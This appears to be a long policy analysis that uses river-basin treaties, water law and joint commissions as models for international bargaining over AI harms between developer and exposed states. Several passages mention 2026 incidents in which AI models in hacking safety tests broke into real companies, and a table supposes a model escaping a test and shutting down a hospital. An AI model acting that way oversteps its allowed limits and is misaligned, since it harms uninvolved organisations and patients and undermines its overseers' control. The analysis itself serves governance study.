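A payment doesn't always show which state held the right. A rich downstream state may pay for a poor neighbour's treatment plant because the neighbour can't afford one. Treaties also record only successful bargains, so they leave out cases where an upstream state refused to discuss its pollution or cleaned it up without a treaty. The 22 treaties are good evidence that victims often pay when states reach a deal, but they can't show how often one-way harm leads to a deal.

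### Electricity for water on the Syr Darya

Kyrgyzstan's Toktogul Dam stands on the Naryn, which feeds the Syr Darya, and supplies 40% of the country's electricity. Kyrgyzstan most needs that electricity in winter, while farmers in Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan need the water in summer. During a drought in 2021, the two downstream states agreed to sell Kyrgyzstan cheap electricity from other sources in return for letting the river flow. Fan calls this a Coasean solution and contrasts it with the Mekong, where the states reached no such deal.

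A swap can succeed where a cash offer would fail. When a state pays cash, it gives up exactly what the other side receives. But electricity from a gas-fired power station may cost Uzbekistan much less than it is worth to a Kyrgyz household in January, so Uzbekistan can get a large concession while giving up relatively little.

The three states had tried to make such swaps routine in 1998 by agreeing that the downstream states would send fuel and power in return for summer water. They had to settle the quantities every year, and the fuel often came late or fell short. When it did, Kyrgyzstan released more water in winter to run its turbines. In wet years, downstream farmers needed less water from the river, so their governments had less reason to send fuel, though Kyrgyzstan still needed it for the winter. The arrangement had largely broken down by the mid-2000s.

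The 2021 deal therefore shows that neighbours can find a good exchange in a crisis, while the earlier deal shows how hard it is to keep one going. Fan's data are too old to show how the 2021 deal affected farmers.

### Sixty years of shared gains on the Columbia

The Columbia flows from British Columbia into the United States, where spring floods were a serious danger. Under a treaty in force since 1964, Canada built three dams to hold back water. In return, the United States paid $64.4 million for sixty years of assured flood protection. It also agreed to give Canada half of the extra electricity that American dams could produce from the steadier flow (Bankes, 2025, *The Modernization of the Columbia River Treaty*).

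Under the Columbia River Treaty, Canada was selling a benefit rather than agreeing to stop a harm, but the bargaining problem is similar because almost all the gains were downstream. Sharing the electricity gave Canada a stake in running its dams well for the Americans, but it also led to disputes. According to NWPB's *Preliminary agreement reached for a modernized Columbia River Treaty*, the United States came to think that its electricity customers were paying too much, and Canada came to think that it was getting too little.

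The assured flood protection expired in September 2024, which gave Canada leverage because the United States could then call on Canadian dams only on vaguer terms. The power terms had no expiry date, so the United States needed leverage of its own. Bankes (2026), in *Continuing Implementation of Revisions to the Columbia River Treaty*, argues that it gained this by withholding approval, from 2018 onwards, of the operating plans that the two sides used to calculate Canada's share. Bankes, a Canadian law professor, infers this motive from a series of official reports, which themselves attribute the delay to the wider negotiations.

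In July 2024 the governments announced a non-binding agreement on a new treaty, and they have since put parts of it into effect. Each year, the United States can choose to reserve flood storage in Canada for $37.6 million. The Spokesman-Review reports that this covers about 40% of the storage under the old arrangement. Canada's share of the power capacity is now 660 megawatts and will fall in steps to 550 from 2034.

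The power terms run until 2044, but the flood terms end in July 2027. Canada is still waiting for an additional yearly payment and more freedom to run its dams to benefit wildlife and Indigenous communities. The United States paused the talks in early 2025 (Columbia Basin Bulletin, *Trump Administration Pauses Columbia River Treaty Negotiations As It Reviews International Engagements*, 2025). A year later, Bankes said that none of the other parts of the agreement had been implemented. BC Hydro, the provincial power company, was still running the dams under the treaty in June 2026 (Government of B.C., *Columbia River Treaty*, 2026).

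So the old bargain has survived, though Bankes thinks the United States got what it most wanted early while Canada has to wait. An exposed state that opened its market in return for a future safeguard would take a similar risk.

### What could change hands over AI

The river cases are only indirect evidence of which offers could work for AI. Cash looks least promising, because the Netherlands was about as rich as France, while Kenya or Chile could hardly pay an American company enough to delay a valuable model.

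Access to customers is a better offer. A government can let a company sell to hospitals and ministries only if it applies a safeguard. The government gives up little if the company agrees. If the company refuses, the country loses a useful service, so countries with small markets will find the threat hard to carry out. The condition may also protect only the buyers. A thief in another country could still use the same model without the safeguard, unless the company finds it simpler to apply it everywhere.

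Exposed states also have data that developers want, such as speech in languages that are rare on the internet. A ministry could offer recordings in return for safety testing in those languages. But a company that already has the recordings no longer needs the ministry, so the ministry would do better to release them in stages, as the company completes the tests. Trading medical records raises a further problem, because the government would make the deal while patients bore the risk of a leak.

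Computing power would flow the other way, from richer states to poorer ones. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), participants at the Barbados summit in November 2026 proposed that governments, businesses and charities provide basic computing power through shared regional pools of chips. They also urged support for an international effort to keep frontier AI under human control. The article mentions no link between the two proposals, but governments could create one by giving access to a pool only to states that help pay for inspections.

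Tying access to a shared computing pool to membership in a safety agreement could reduce free riding, since states can exclude outsiders from the pool but not from the protection that a safer model gives everyone. In the example, a fourth state has no reason to join a group of three and give up 2.75 for protection it already has. It would join if membership also brought computing time worth more than 2.75.

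A developer state could also offer access to its strongest models in return for safeguards in the receiving country. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a comparable exchange, in which states without nuclear weapons accept inspections and can receive help with civilian nuclear power. For AI, a developer state might give another country's cybersecurity agency early access to a model that finds software flaws, provided that the agency protects it from theft. This would help narrow the gap in patching between rich and poor countries, and serving one more user costs the developer little. However, the exchange would restrain only the exposed state, not the developer state.

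Having two developer states makes all these bargains harder. Suppose each gains 10 by skipping the safeguard, and the harm continues unless both apply it. The exposed states would then have to pay more than 20 to avoid 20 in harm, so no deal is possible. They would do better to encourage the United States and China to restrain each other, which might cost them nothing. But a deal between those two would probably cover the dangers they fear, such as attacks on their own networks, and not the loss of jobs in Manila.

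The most realistic bargains are over measures that burden a developer state little and help others a lot, such as prompt warnings about break-ins. A warning might embarrass a company but spare a foreign hospital weeks of disruption.

### Does payment reward threats?

Paying a state to stop a harm can make the harm profitable. Suppose the developer state would apply the safeguard anyway because its own citizens want it. If the exposed states don't know this, the developer state can threaten to skip the safeguard and collect 11 for doing what it had already planned. Payments may also encourage other states to take up the harmful activity, or to announce projects in the hope of being paid to cancel them.

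The Rhine case offers limited support for this worry. After the other countries had agreed to share a bill of 100 million francs, French estimates put the cost of storing the salt at new sites at about five times that. But the protests in Alsace and the failed drilling were real, and the other countries refused to pay more. France looks more like a government with a difficult project than a blackmailer. Nothing in Dieperink's account suggests that the mines increased their dumping to get a better price.

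In the example, exposed states that refuse to pay on principle lose 20 unless they have another way to influence the developer state. The objection to paying is therefore strongest for states with an enforceable legal claim or a market that companies can't afford to lose, and weakest for small states with neither.

The Rhine agreements contained some useful protections. France could keep money only for salt it had stored, at a fixed price per ton, and the promise not to increase discharges made it harder to profit by threatening to discharge more. An AI agreement could similarly pay only for safeguards beyond those a company already applied on a date before the talks began. Otherwise the company could weaken its policy and then charge for restoring it.

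Compliance would be harder to verify with AI. Inspectors can count tons of salt, but a developer can run a safety test carelessly and still report that it ran the test. Offers in kind may help, because they are less attractive than cash to a state or company that is bluffing. For instance, if the terms forbid other uses, recordings of Swahili speech for safety testing are worth most to a company that intends to make its model safe in Swahili.

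## What does international law require of the upstream state?

The Dutch paid France to keep salt out of the Rhine partly because they weren't sure they would win in court. A downstream state with a strong legal claim has less reason to pay. Until well into the twentieth century, lawyers disagreed about whether downstream states had such a claim.

### From absolute sovereignty to a duty to consult

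In 1894 Mexico protested that American farmers were draining the Rio Grande. The US Attorney General, Judson Harmon, wrote in a legal opinion that every nation has absolute sovereignty within its own territory, so the United States could divert as much of the river as it wanted. Downstream states also relied on sovereignty, arguing that it entitled them to receive the river undiminished. Criddle and Fox-Decent (2026), in *Rivers*, point out that two countries can't both have absolute control of the same water. In practice the United States negotiated, and in a 1906 treaty it promised Mexico 60,000 acre-feet a year (about 74 million cubic metres), while Mexico dropped its claims over the diversions.

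Later arbitrations rejected both absolute positions. The Trail Smelter case concerned a private smelter in Canada whose fumes damaged property in the United States. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, to cause such injury in another state. The rule applied only if the injury was serious and the evidence was "clear and convincing". The tribunal had little need to discuss how careful Canada should have been, because the two governments had already settled that Canada was responsible.

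In the Lake Lanoux case, France planned to send water from a lake in the Pyrenees through a power station and return it by tunnel before the river reached Spain. Spain claimed the project needed its consent. In 1957 the tribunal disagreed, because a veto would have let Spain block any development on French territory. But it held that France had to consult Spain in good faith and make a real effort to accommodate its interests, not merely note its complaints. It found that France had done so.

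Spain also objected that the project would make it depend on France for its water. The tribunal answered that France couldn't cut off the water without seriously hurting itself. An exposed state whose hospitals rely on an American AI model could raise the same objection, but the tribunal's answer would be less reassuring, because an American company could stop serving one small country without losing much.

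### Fair shares, significant harm and advance notice

Two conventions set out the law of shared rivers. European states wrote the 1992 Helsinki Convention after a disaster at a Sandoz chemical plant in Switzerland poisoned the Rhine in 1986. The convention requires members to prevent, control and reduce cross-border pollution, including by licensing waste-water discharges and using the best available technology. The 1997 UN Watercourses Convention covers the sharing of water as well as pollution. The United States and China have joined neither, but most lawyers think the main rules also bind non-members as customary law, meaning practices that states follow because they consider them legally binding.

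Under the rule of equitable and reasonable use, each state on a river has a right to a fair share of its benefits. The 1997 UN Watercourses Convention lists factors to weigh in deciding that share, including the river's natural features, each state's social and economic needs, and the effects of one state's use on the others, but it gives no formula for calculating it.

The no-significant-harm rule requires a state to take "all appropriate measures" to avoid causing significant harm to other states that share the river. This is a standard of due diligence, so a state that took proper care has not broken the rule even if harm occurs.

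Before a state builds something that may have a significant adverse effect on its neighbours, it must notify them and send them the technical data. It must normally wait six months for their reply, and negotiate if they object. The neighbours have a right to be heard, but they cannot veto the project, as the tribunal held in the Lake Lanoux arbitration.

The duties to use a river equitably and to avoid significant harm can conflict. Suppose a river carries 100 units of water, and farmers downstream have long used 90 of them. A poorer state upstream wants 20 units for its first large irrigation scheme, which would leave 80 for the farmers. The downstream state can call the loss of 10 units significant harm, while the upstream state can say that a fifth of the river is a modest share. States that developed early, often downstream, tend to favour the no-harm rule because it protects what they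 already use, while upstream states that want to catch up favour equitable use. *Swimming Against the Current* (Meshel, 2020) describes this pattern on the Nile, where Ethiopia defended its new dam as equitable use and Egypt called it significant harm.

Most scholars rank equitable use above the duty not to cause significant harm, or treat the two rules as complementary. McIntyre (2020) takes this majority view in *The Current State of Development of the No Significant Harm Principle*. If a use is equitable overall, the downstream state may have to tolerate some harm, but the upstream state must keep that harm as small as possible and may owe compensation.

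Meshel wants the no-harm rule to come first, but would also count the harm of forbidding a project. In the example, a court would compare the 10 units that the downstream farmers lose with the 20 that the upstream farmers would go without. The upstream state could still win, depending on what the water produces in each place, so the gap between Meshel and the majority is smaller than the ranking suggests. The main advantage of Meshel's approach is that a judge would compare two harms instead of weighing a long, open list of factors.

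The no-harm rule fits AI better than equitable use does. Equitable use is a rule for dividing a limited resource, so it might help with scarce chips but not with models.

### Why states so rarely lose

In the Pulp Mills case, Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised pulp mills on the river between them without first informing their joint commission, which a 1975 treaty required it to do. In 2010 the International Court of Justice agreed that Uruguay had broken its duties to inform and negotiate, but found no breach of its duty to prevent pollution. Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, notes that the Court considered declaring the breach a sufficient remedy. Uruguay did not have to pay damages and could go ahead with the project.

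Two disputes between Costa Rica and Nicaragua over the San Juan river ended similarly in 2015. The Court found that neither country had proved significant harm from the other's works, though Costa Rica should have assessed the environmental impact of a new road. In 2018 the Court awarded Costa Rica compensation for environmental damage, the first time it had recognised such a claim. But Nicaragua had caused that damage by violating Costa Rica's territory, which is easier to establish than an upstream state's failure to take care.

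McIntyre (2020), in *State responsibility in international law for transboundary water-related harm*, asks why courts rarely hold a state responsible for harm to a river, even though the effects usually appear quickly and the source is fairly easy to identify. One reason is that nobody knows exactly how much care a state must take. Governments are reluctant to sue under a vague standard, so courts get few chances to clarify it. Proving the cause is also hard when there are many polluters and many victims. And a state that proves only a breach of procedure, without material harm, can expect only a limited remedy.

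The threshold for significant harm is also uncertain. The International Law Commission's *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), a set of articles by the UN's legal experts, defines significant harm as more than "detectable" but not necessarily "serious". The harm must have a real effect on something like health, industry or property, and that effect must be measurable by objective standards. The Commission admits that the word "significant" is ambiguous and that whether harm meets the threshold depends on the case.

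States have mostly looked for other solutions, such as the deal over salt in the Rhine. After the Sandoz disaster, the Swiss government made a rare admission of fault, acknowledging that it hadn't taken due care in regulating its pharmaceutical industry.

This should worry exposed states, because a government could hardly produce clear and convincing evidence of an intrusion that its own citizens had missed. Some victims of Anthropic's test break-ins did not notice them.

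### Which AI harms have "physical consequences"?

The Commission's articles are the most detailed statement of a state's duty to prevent harm abroad. They are not a treaty, but courts and scholars often use them as evidence of customary law. The articles cover lawful activities that risk causing significant harm in another state "through their physical consequences". The Commission chose these words to exclude harm from monetary, social and economic policies.

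The Commission's commentary illustrates the limit of the articles with a stockpile of weapons. The articles cover the risk that the stockpile will explode by accident, because that risk comes from the nature of the explosives. They don't cover the risk that a government will fire the weapons, because that depends on a further decision. The table applies the same reasoning to AI. Its answers are inferences from the commentary, since no international court has ruled on these questions.

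| Harm in another state | Is the harm physical? | Does it happen without a further human decision? | Do the articles cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres add to climate change or use up shared water | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model escapes from a test and shuts down a hospital, and patients die | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| A model escapes from a test and copies a company's records | Doubtful | Yes | Doubtful |
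| A terrorist uses a model to help make a poison | Yes | No | Probably not |
| A thief uses a model to steal tax records | Doubtful | No | Probably not |
| A bank replaces a foreign call centre with a chatbot | No | No | No |

The effects of data centres are the easiest to fit into existing law. *Extraterritorial Environmental Accountability of AI Data Centers* applies the rules on cross-border harm to them, using data on 247 projects announced between 2018 and 2025. But these effects are a small part of what worries exposed states.

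The test break-ins of 2026 resemble the accidental explosion, since nobody told the models to attack real companies. It is unclear, however, whether copying data counts as a physical consequence. A lawyer for the victim could argue that every intrusion changes the state of a machine that someone owns. The developer state would reply that the Commission meant effects that follow from laws of nature, such as poison spreading in water. Pemmaraju, who guided the Commission's work on the articles to completion, thinks parts of the duty of care may apply to cyberattacks. But Pemmaraju says the articles do not cover some risks, such as those without physical consequences or a traceable source, and that these need separate treatment.

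An older rule may suit theft and sabotage better. In 1949, in a case between Britain and Albania, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. The rule doesn't mention physical consequences, but it applies only if the state knows about the acts. If Mexico had told the United States which account the thieves were using, and the American authorities had done nothing, Mexico would have a stronger claim.

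Luo (2026) similarly relies on due diligence to address hostile AI operations that fall short of armed force. States would have a legal duty to exercise due diligence, and they would carry it out by controlling computing power. Luo argues that they should do this rather than relabel the operations as uses of force, or wait for the damage and then argue about liability. A government might, for example, require cloud companies to check who is renting large numbers of chips. That could help against an attacker who needs a lot of computing power, but much less against a thief with an ordinary chatbot subscription.

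### What a developer state owes for its companies

A state is not normally responsible for what a private company does, and Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* notes that an AI agent's acts are not directly attributable to a state either. The state is responsible for its own failure to regulate, as Switzerland was after the Sandoz spill. A claim against the United States over a break-in by an American model would therefore depend on what the government had done to prevent it.

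Under the Commission's articles, a government should require authorisation before a hazardous activity starts, ensure that the risk to other countries is assessed, monitor the operator and enforce its rules. It must take more care as the danger grows, and rich, well-governed states must do more than poor ones. The United States and China could not credibly claim to lack the resources.

In 2011 an international tribunal advised that a state sponsoring a private company to mine the deep seabed is liable for damage only if the state failed in its own duties and the victim proves that this failure caused the damage. If the state did everything required of it and the company can't pay, the victim bears the rest of the loss. By analogy, a state with a good licensing system for AI developers could owe nothing when a licensed model caused harm abroad.

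A state that doesn't license developers would have a weaker defence. The Confederate warship *Alabama*, built in a British yard, attacked Union shipping during the American Civil War, and the United States later brought a claim against Britain. Britain argued that it owed only the care that governments ordinarily take in their own affairs. The tribunal rejected this in 1872, holding that a government whose laws are too weak has a duty to change them. The case concerned wartime neutrality, but the Commission cites it as authority on due diligence in general. By the same reasoning, a developer state couldn't excuse itself by saying its laws gave it no power over AI companies.

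Ignorance is not a complete defence either. A state is not responsible for risks that nobody could have foreseen, but it is judged by what a properly informed observer would have known, and it has a continuing duty to look for risks. Before July 2026, a government might have argued that nobody expected a safety test to lead to break-ins at real companies. After disclosures from four developers, it would struggle to make that argument about the next such incident.

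Developer states would still have strong arguments. When governments consult on preventive measures, the Commission wants them to weigh the importance of the activity, the cost of prevention, how much the affected state will help to pay, and the standards the affected state applies to the same activity at home. The United States could point to the benefits of AI and ask why an exposed state with no rules for its own AI companies expects stricter ones abroad. Even Britain might find that question awkward, because its AI Security Institute accidentally attacked real targets in its own tests.

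Agreed standards would help the exposed states. The Commission treats accepted international standards as a reference point for judging whether a government's measures were suitable. If states agreed on how to isolate a hacking test from the internet, a court could compare a government's rules with that standard. The agreement might help even if it was not binding.

### How far the climate opinion reaches

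In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice confirmed that customary law requires states to use due diligence to prevent harm to the climate, and it called this standard "stringent". According to a commentary from the University of Auckland, the duty can apply even to an activity that is insignificant on its own, because the danger comes from the sum of all emissions over time. States must also coordinate their response.

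The reasoning about small contributions could matter for AI. Suppose criminals abroad use American models to cheat a million Kenyans out of $20 each. No single fraud is significant harm to Kenya, but together they cost its people $20 million. If a court counted the total, Kenya's claim would no longer fail for lack of significant harm. The reasoning might also prevent the United States and China from each arguing that the other's models did most of the damage.

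The opinion is probably only a limited guide for AI, because it is not binding and concerns physical harm to the environment. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it comes from, and governments keep inventories of emissions, but nobody keeps an inventory of frauds sorted by the AI model that helped commit them. The Court also kept its usual test for compensation, under which a state must show a sufficiently direct and certain link between the wrongful act and its own loss. The opinion is therefore more useful to an exposed state that wants a developer state to tighten its rules than to one that wants compensation.

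### Compensation without proof of fault

The Commission's *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* start from the fact that serious cross-border harm can occur even when a state has done everything the law requires. Compensation for victims may then have to come from someone who has done nothing wrong.

Nuclear power has the most developed liability system. In November 2025 Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, called for governments to force AI companies to buy nuclear-style insurance. Tran describes how this works under the Paris Convention on nuclear accidents. The plant's operator is liable without proof of fault, and all claims go to the operator, so victims don't have to work out which supplier made the mistake. Compensation comes in layers, with at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the operator's state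 and €300 million from the member states together. If an accident caused €1.4 billion of damage, the first two layers would pay €1.2 billion and the member states the remaining €200 million.

It is hard to say who the "operator" of an AI system is. In Tran's example of the Southeast Asian medical chatbot, the small local company couldn't pay for a major disaster, but the American developer may have had no control over what the company built. States would also have to agree on what counts as an AI incident and where it happened. Under the nuclear conventions, claims go to the courts of the country where the accident occurred. If an AI incident were treated as occurring where the model ran, a patient in Nairobi might have to sue in California.

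For sudden, large shocks, such as an attack on a power grid, Tran looks to the emergency role of the International Monetary Fund, which can organise help for a country in financial crisis without first deciding who was to blame. For injuries to individuals, the closest precedent is the scheme that compensated people harmed by Covid-19 vaccines without proof of fault, even in countries with weak courts. A similar scheme would suit many exposed states. But vaccines served an urgent public need, while private companies develop AI mostly for profit. Tran warns that if governments paid for the damage, the public would bear the losses while companies kept the gains, and companies might take more risks.

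Environmental agreements offer the least encouragement. Slow harms, such as damage to a country's culture or the effects of biased systems, build up over years and have no single cause. Governments have argued for decades about who should pay for comparable environmental damage, and Tran expects rivalry between the United States and China to make agreement on AI even harder. An international fund could start without one of them, but it would then have to leave people harmed by that state's companies uncompensated or charge everyone else for those companies' mistakes. The nuclear regimes had a similar gap until the late 1980s, because an accident in a member state of the Paris Convention didn't automatically create liability for damage in countries that belonged to the Vienna Convention.

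Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, objects to relying on lawsuits at all. Society depends heavily on AI developers to discover the dangers of their own models, and Ramakrishnan argues that liability is inadequate and in some respects makes matters worse. For example, a company may avoid looking for dangers if it would have to pay more for those it knew about. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to investigate and reduce the risks before harm occurs.

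Liability without fault weakens that incentive, because the company pays whether or not it knew. But the company could still gain from hiding an incident that the victims hadn't noticed. Insurers would have a related problem, since they need records of past losses to set a price, and most of those records belong to the companies they would insure.

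## What do joint commissions achieve?

Courts deal with harm after it has happened, and usually only if both governments agree to appear. Many states that share a river also have a joint commission, a standing body through which officials or engineers from each country deal with the river. A commentary on Article 33 of the UN Watercourses Convention, on disputes, quotes the lawyer Stephen McCaffrey's view that joint commissions are generally the best equipped to establish the facts.

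### Five powers

Commissions differ mainly in what their governments let them do. The table lists five powers, roughly in order of how much a state gives up by granting them.

| Power | What the commission can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Study a question and recommend an answer that governments can ignore | US–Canada commission's reports on pollution |
| Monitor | Collect measurements or check those the states supply | Rhine commission's water-quality stations |
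| Inspect | Visit dams and other works on a member's territory | Indus commission's tours |
| Decide | Approve a project or set how much water a dam releases | US–Canada commission's control of Lake Ontario's outflow |
| Settle disputes | Resolve a disagreement, or send it on to someone who can | Indus commission as the first stage for India and Pakistan |

Dinar, Katz and colleagues note in *Climate Change, Conflict, and Cooperation* (2014) that joint bodies range from loose arrangements to formal international organisations. Some are little more than a regular meeting. The Mekong River Commission, at the formal end, has a council that makes policy, a committee that takes technical decisions and a permanent secretariat.

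### The United States and Canada

Canada and the United States created the International Joint Commission (IJC) by treaty in 1909, and each appoints three of its six commissioners. Neither country may build a dam that raises the water on the other's side of the border without the commission's approval, unless the two governments make a separate agreement. A board under the commission still decides how much water leaves Lake Ontario through a dam on the St Lawrence. New York State sued the commission after floods around the lake in 2017 and 2019, so governments can shift some of the blame for a decision by delegating it.

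The commission's power to make binding decisions mostly covers lakes and rivers along the border, where each country can flood the other. On rivers that cross the border, where harm runs one way, the treaty leaves the upstream state in control of the water on its own side. The two governments accepted binding decisions mostly where each could harm the other.

The commission can only advise on pollution, and only when asked, but its advice has mattered. In 1931 it recommended that Canada pay $350,000 for damage from the Trail smelter. The United States at first refused the sum but accepted it in the 1935 agreement that sent the rest of the dispute to the tribunal. In the 1970s the United States was the upstream state, and it planned an irrigation scheme in North Dakota that could have carried foreign fish and diseases into Manitoba's rivers. The commission advised in 1977 against building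 the parts that would affect Canada, and Congress later cut the scheme back.

The treaty lets either government refer a question to the commission alone, but by custom they do so together. This weakens the commission because it gives the upstream state something close to a veto over investigations. For example, coal mines in British Columbia release selenium, which is toxic to fish, into a river system that flows into Montana and Idaho. Indigenous nations pressed for an investigation for about a decade before the governments requested one in 2024.

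### India and Pakistan

The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 gave India the three eastern rivers of the Indus system and Pakistan the three western ones. The western rivers flow through Indian-controlled territory first, and India may build hydroelectric dams there within strict limits on their design and storage. The Permanent Indus Commission has one member from each country, normally an engineer. The treaty requires them to meet at least once a year and tour the rivers every five years, and either can ask to see a particular site. A Pakistani official could therefore inspect an Indian dam in Kashmir, which both countries claim.

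The commission has one member from each country, so neither can outvote the other. If the two disagree, a technical question goes to a neutral expert and a legal one to a court of arbitration. In the 2000s they could not agree on India's Baglihar dam on the Chenab, so the World Bank appointed an expert at Pakistan's request. In 2007 the expert let India go ahead but required changes to the design, including a lower dam. Without a way to refer the dispute to someone outside the commission, India could have finished the dam while the commissioners still disagreed.

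The commission outlasted wars in 1965, 1971 and 1999. Dinar and colleagues cite research by the political scientist Neda Zawahri, who attributes much of the stable cooperation after 1960 to the commission's ability to negotiate, monitor and manage. An explanation that gives the commission less credit is that the treaty was easy for both governments to keep. It gave each country its own rivers, which left the commission little to manage jointly, and for decades India had few dams with which to hold back Pakistan's water.

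Cooperation on the Indus then became harder, as India built more on the western rivers and relations with Pakistan worsened. The commission last held a regular meeting in 2022. India suspended the treaty in April 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Kashmir. A court of arbitration has since ruled that India can't end the court's proceedings by suspending the treaty, but India doesn't recognise the court. Pakistan's inspections depended on India letting its inspectors in, so Pakistan lost them just when it most wanted to know what India was doing.

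### Counting treaty features against armed disputes

Two famous commissions are too few to generalise from. In *Weathering climate change* (2012), Tir and Stinnett used 315 river treaties to test whether stronger institutions reduce armed conflict. They checked each treaty for four features. Of the treaties signed between 1950 and 2000, 47% provided for joint monitoring, 35% for a procedure to resolve conflicts, 35% for delegating authority to an international organisation such as a joint commission, and only 7% for enforcement.

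For each pair of states that had signed a treaty, they recorded whether a militarised dispute (one state threatening, displaying or using force against the other) began in each year up to 2000. They then estimated how the chance of a dispute changed with the number of features and with the water available to the drier state, controlling for distance, alliances, trade, relative power and type of government.

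The table shows the estimated fall in the yearly chance of a dispute, compared with a treaty that has none of the features. The first column of results gives the main estimate. The other columns come from a second equation, in which the effect can vary with water supply.

| Features in the treaty | Headline | Severe scarcity | Typical supply | Plentiful water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 18% | 16% | 11% |
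| 2 | 42% | 34% | 29% | 21% |
| 3 | 58% | 46% | 41% | 29% |
| 4 | 71% | 56% | 50% | 37% |

The 71% figure doesn't fit the equation it is supposed to come from. In that equation, each extra feature multiplies the odds of a dispute by about 0.84, so four features multiply them by 0.84⁴, or about 0.5. The probability can't fall by a larger proportion than the odds, so the largest possible reduction is about half. The 50% figure for a typical water supply agrees with this and is the safer one to quote.

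Pairs of states with more institutional features had fewer disputes, and disputes rose by about 40% between plentiful water and severe scarcity. The number of treaties two states had signed made no clear difference. The evidence is weaker for Tir and Stinnett's conclusion that institutions help most where water is scarcest. The table seems to show this, but the estimate of the effect is smaller than its margin of error.

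The armed disputes in the data don't have to be about water. Tir and Stinnett reasonably argue that a quarrel over a river can sour relations in general, but a fall in all armed disputes is still indirect evidence about rivers. Like any count of institutions, the index also includes some that no longer work. Because it adds the four features together, it can't show whether the commission, the monitoring or something else caused the fall.

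### Members that quarrel more and agree more

Mitchell and Zawahri (2015), in *The effectiveness of treaty design in addressing water disputes*, examined treaty features separately, using data on river claims, which are open diplomatic disagreements over a river that crosses a border. Clauses on information exchange and on enforcement were linked to the best outcomes. Where a treaty had them, claims were less likely to become militarised disputes, and negotiations were more likely to resolve the issue. Enforcement clauses were also associated with more attempts at settlement by third parties and better compliance with the agreements that states reached.

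States that belonged to the same river basin organisation, another name for a joint commission, were more likely to have militarised disputes over their claims and less open to settlement by a third party. But they were more likely to reach agreement when they negotiated peacefully.

Commissions may look harmful because troubled rivers are more likely to get them, just as people in hospital are sicker than people at home. Tir and Stinnett cite earlier studies in which water scarcity made states more likely to sign river treaties and to put more institutions in them. But they also cite evidence that earlier conflicts between two states did not predict whether they would sign a treaty or how many institutions it would include. Boyes and Lynch-Dombroski (2025), in *River Conflicts and Hydrological Dominance*, say that why some rivers get institutionalised agreements is poorly understood, and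 suggest that it may depend on which state dominates the river's flow. This explanation is therefore plausible but unproven.

Another possibility is that commissions settle the easy disagreements before they become diplomatic claims, which raises the share of claims that turn militarised. Suppose two groups of states each have 20 disagreements, 16 easy and four hard, and half of the hard ones lead to threats of force. In the group without a commission, all 20 become claims, and two of them, or 10%, turn militarised. In the other group, engineers on a commission settle 12 of the easy ones, so only eight become claims, and the two that turn militarised make up 25%. The commission looks harmful, although it settled 12 disagreements and caused no threats.

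This second reading explains the armed disputes but not the agreements. The remaining claims should be harder to settle, yet members reached more agreements, which suggests that commissions help states negotiate.

The third reading is that some commissions make matters worse. A government that already has a joint body may refuse an outside mediator, leaving nobody to help if the body deadlocks. This fits the finding on third parties. The Indus treaty avoids the problem by specifying in advance what happens after a deadlock.

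There are too few cases to choose between these readings with confidence. The Issue Correlates of War (ICOW) project, which collected the claims, lists 82 claims between pairs of states, with 190 attempts at peaceful settlement but only 19 militarised disputes. Mitchell and Zawahri's sample may differ somewhat, but a few rivers could easily decide a result about armed disputes. The finding on agreements probably rests on more cases.

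For AI, the finding on agreements also matters more, because armed conflict between exposed and developer states is very unlikely. If the river result holds for AI, a joint body would lead states to agree more often, but it would need clauses on information and enforcement to keep serious disputes from getting worse.

### Strong treaties and weak administrations

A treaty that limits water use achieves little if officials can't stop farmers from taking the water. Karreth and Tir (2017) tested this in *International Agreement Design and the Moderating Role of Domestic Bureaucratic Quality*, using events that the Basins at Risk project scored from hostile to friendly. Their data contain 11,197 yearly observations of pairs of states between 1984 and 2006. They counted the same four treaty features and added a rating of each country's civil service for competence and political independence, using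 the lower rating in each pair.

When both states had strong civil services, the chance of at least one cooperative event in a year rose from 7% if their treaty had none of the four features to 20% if it had three and more than 25% if it had all four. When at least one state had a weak civil service, the chance reached only 14% even with all four. In these pairs, enforcement clauses were associated with less cooperation. Karreth and Tir suggest that failing to carry out a strict treaty adds a new grievance to the old one.

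They illustrate the difference with two treaties. Israel raised water prices and gave households water-saving devices so that it could deliver the water it owed Jordan, and Jordan helped farmers switch to sprinklers. Under the Indus treaty, weaker administrations in India and Pakistan struggled with growing demand, leaving both governments with angry citizens and little room for compromise. They give a similar account of the Uruguay River. Argentina and Uruguay, whose civil services did not rate highly at the time, had a joint commission, but it could not resolve their dispute over pulp mills, which ended up at the International Court of Justice.

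The result is more robust than most in this literature. It holds when Karreth and Tir compare each pair of states only with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between pairs, such as old friendships, and when they control for long-running rivalries. Past cooperation also hardly predicted which pairs had more treaty features. A less convincing check uses the number of states in a basin to predict the number of treaty features, assuming that the number of states affects cooperation in no other way. But ten states have a harder time agreeing than two, whatever their treaty contains.

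The lesson for AI is slightly different because most duties would fall on the developer states, which have large and capable administrations. But the rating also covers independence from political pressure, and a government trying to win an AI race may pressure its own inspectors. Exposed states would still need officials who can act on the warnings they receive.

### How a commission calms a dispute

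Statistics on treaties can't show what commissioners do when a dispute starts. Zawahri, Schmeier and McCracken (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Joint Basin Institutions in Managing International Water Disputes*, compared the Indus and Mekong commissions with the joint committee on the Euphrates and Tigris. They conclude that three design features matter, each at a different stage of a dispute: data exchange, notification of planned projects, and a mechanism for resolving conflicts.

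When a river runs low, shared measurements can show whether the cause is a drought or a neighbour's dam. Notice of a new dam lets the downstream state object while the design can still change. A mechanism for resolving conflicts is necessary only once shared measurements and notice have failed. A commission that has only this mechanism would therefore enter every dispute late, after both governments have taken a public position.

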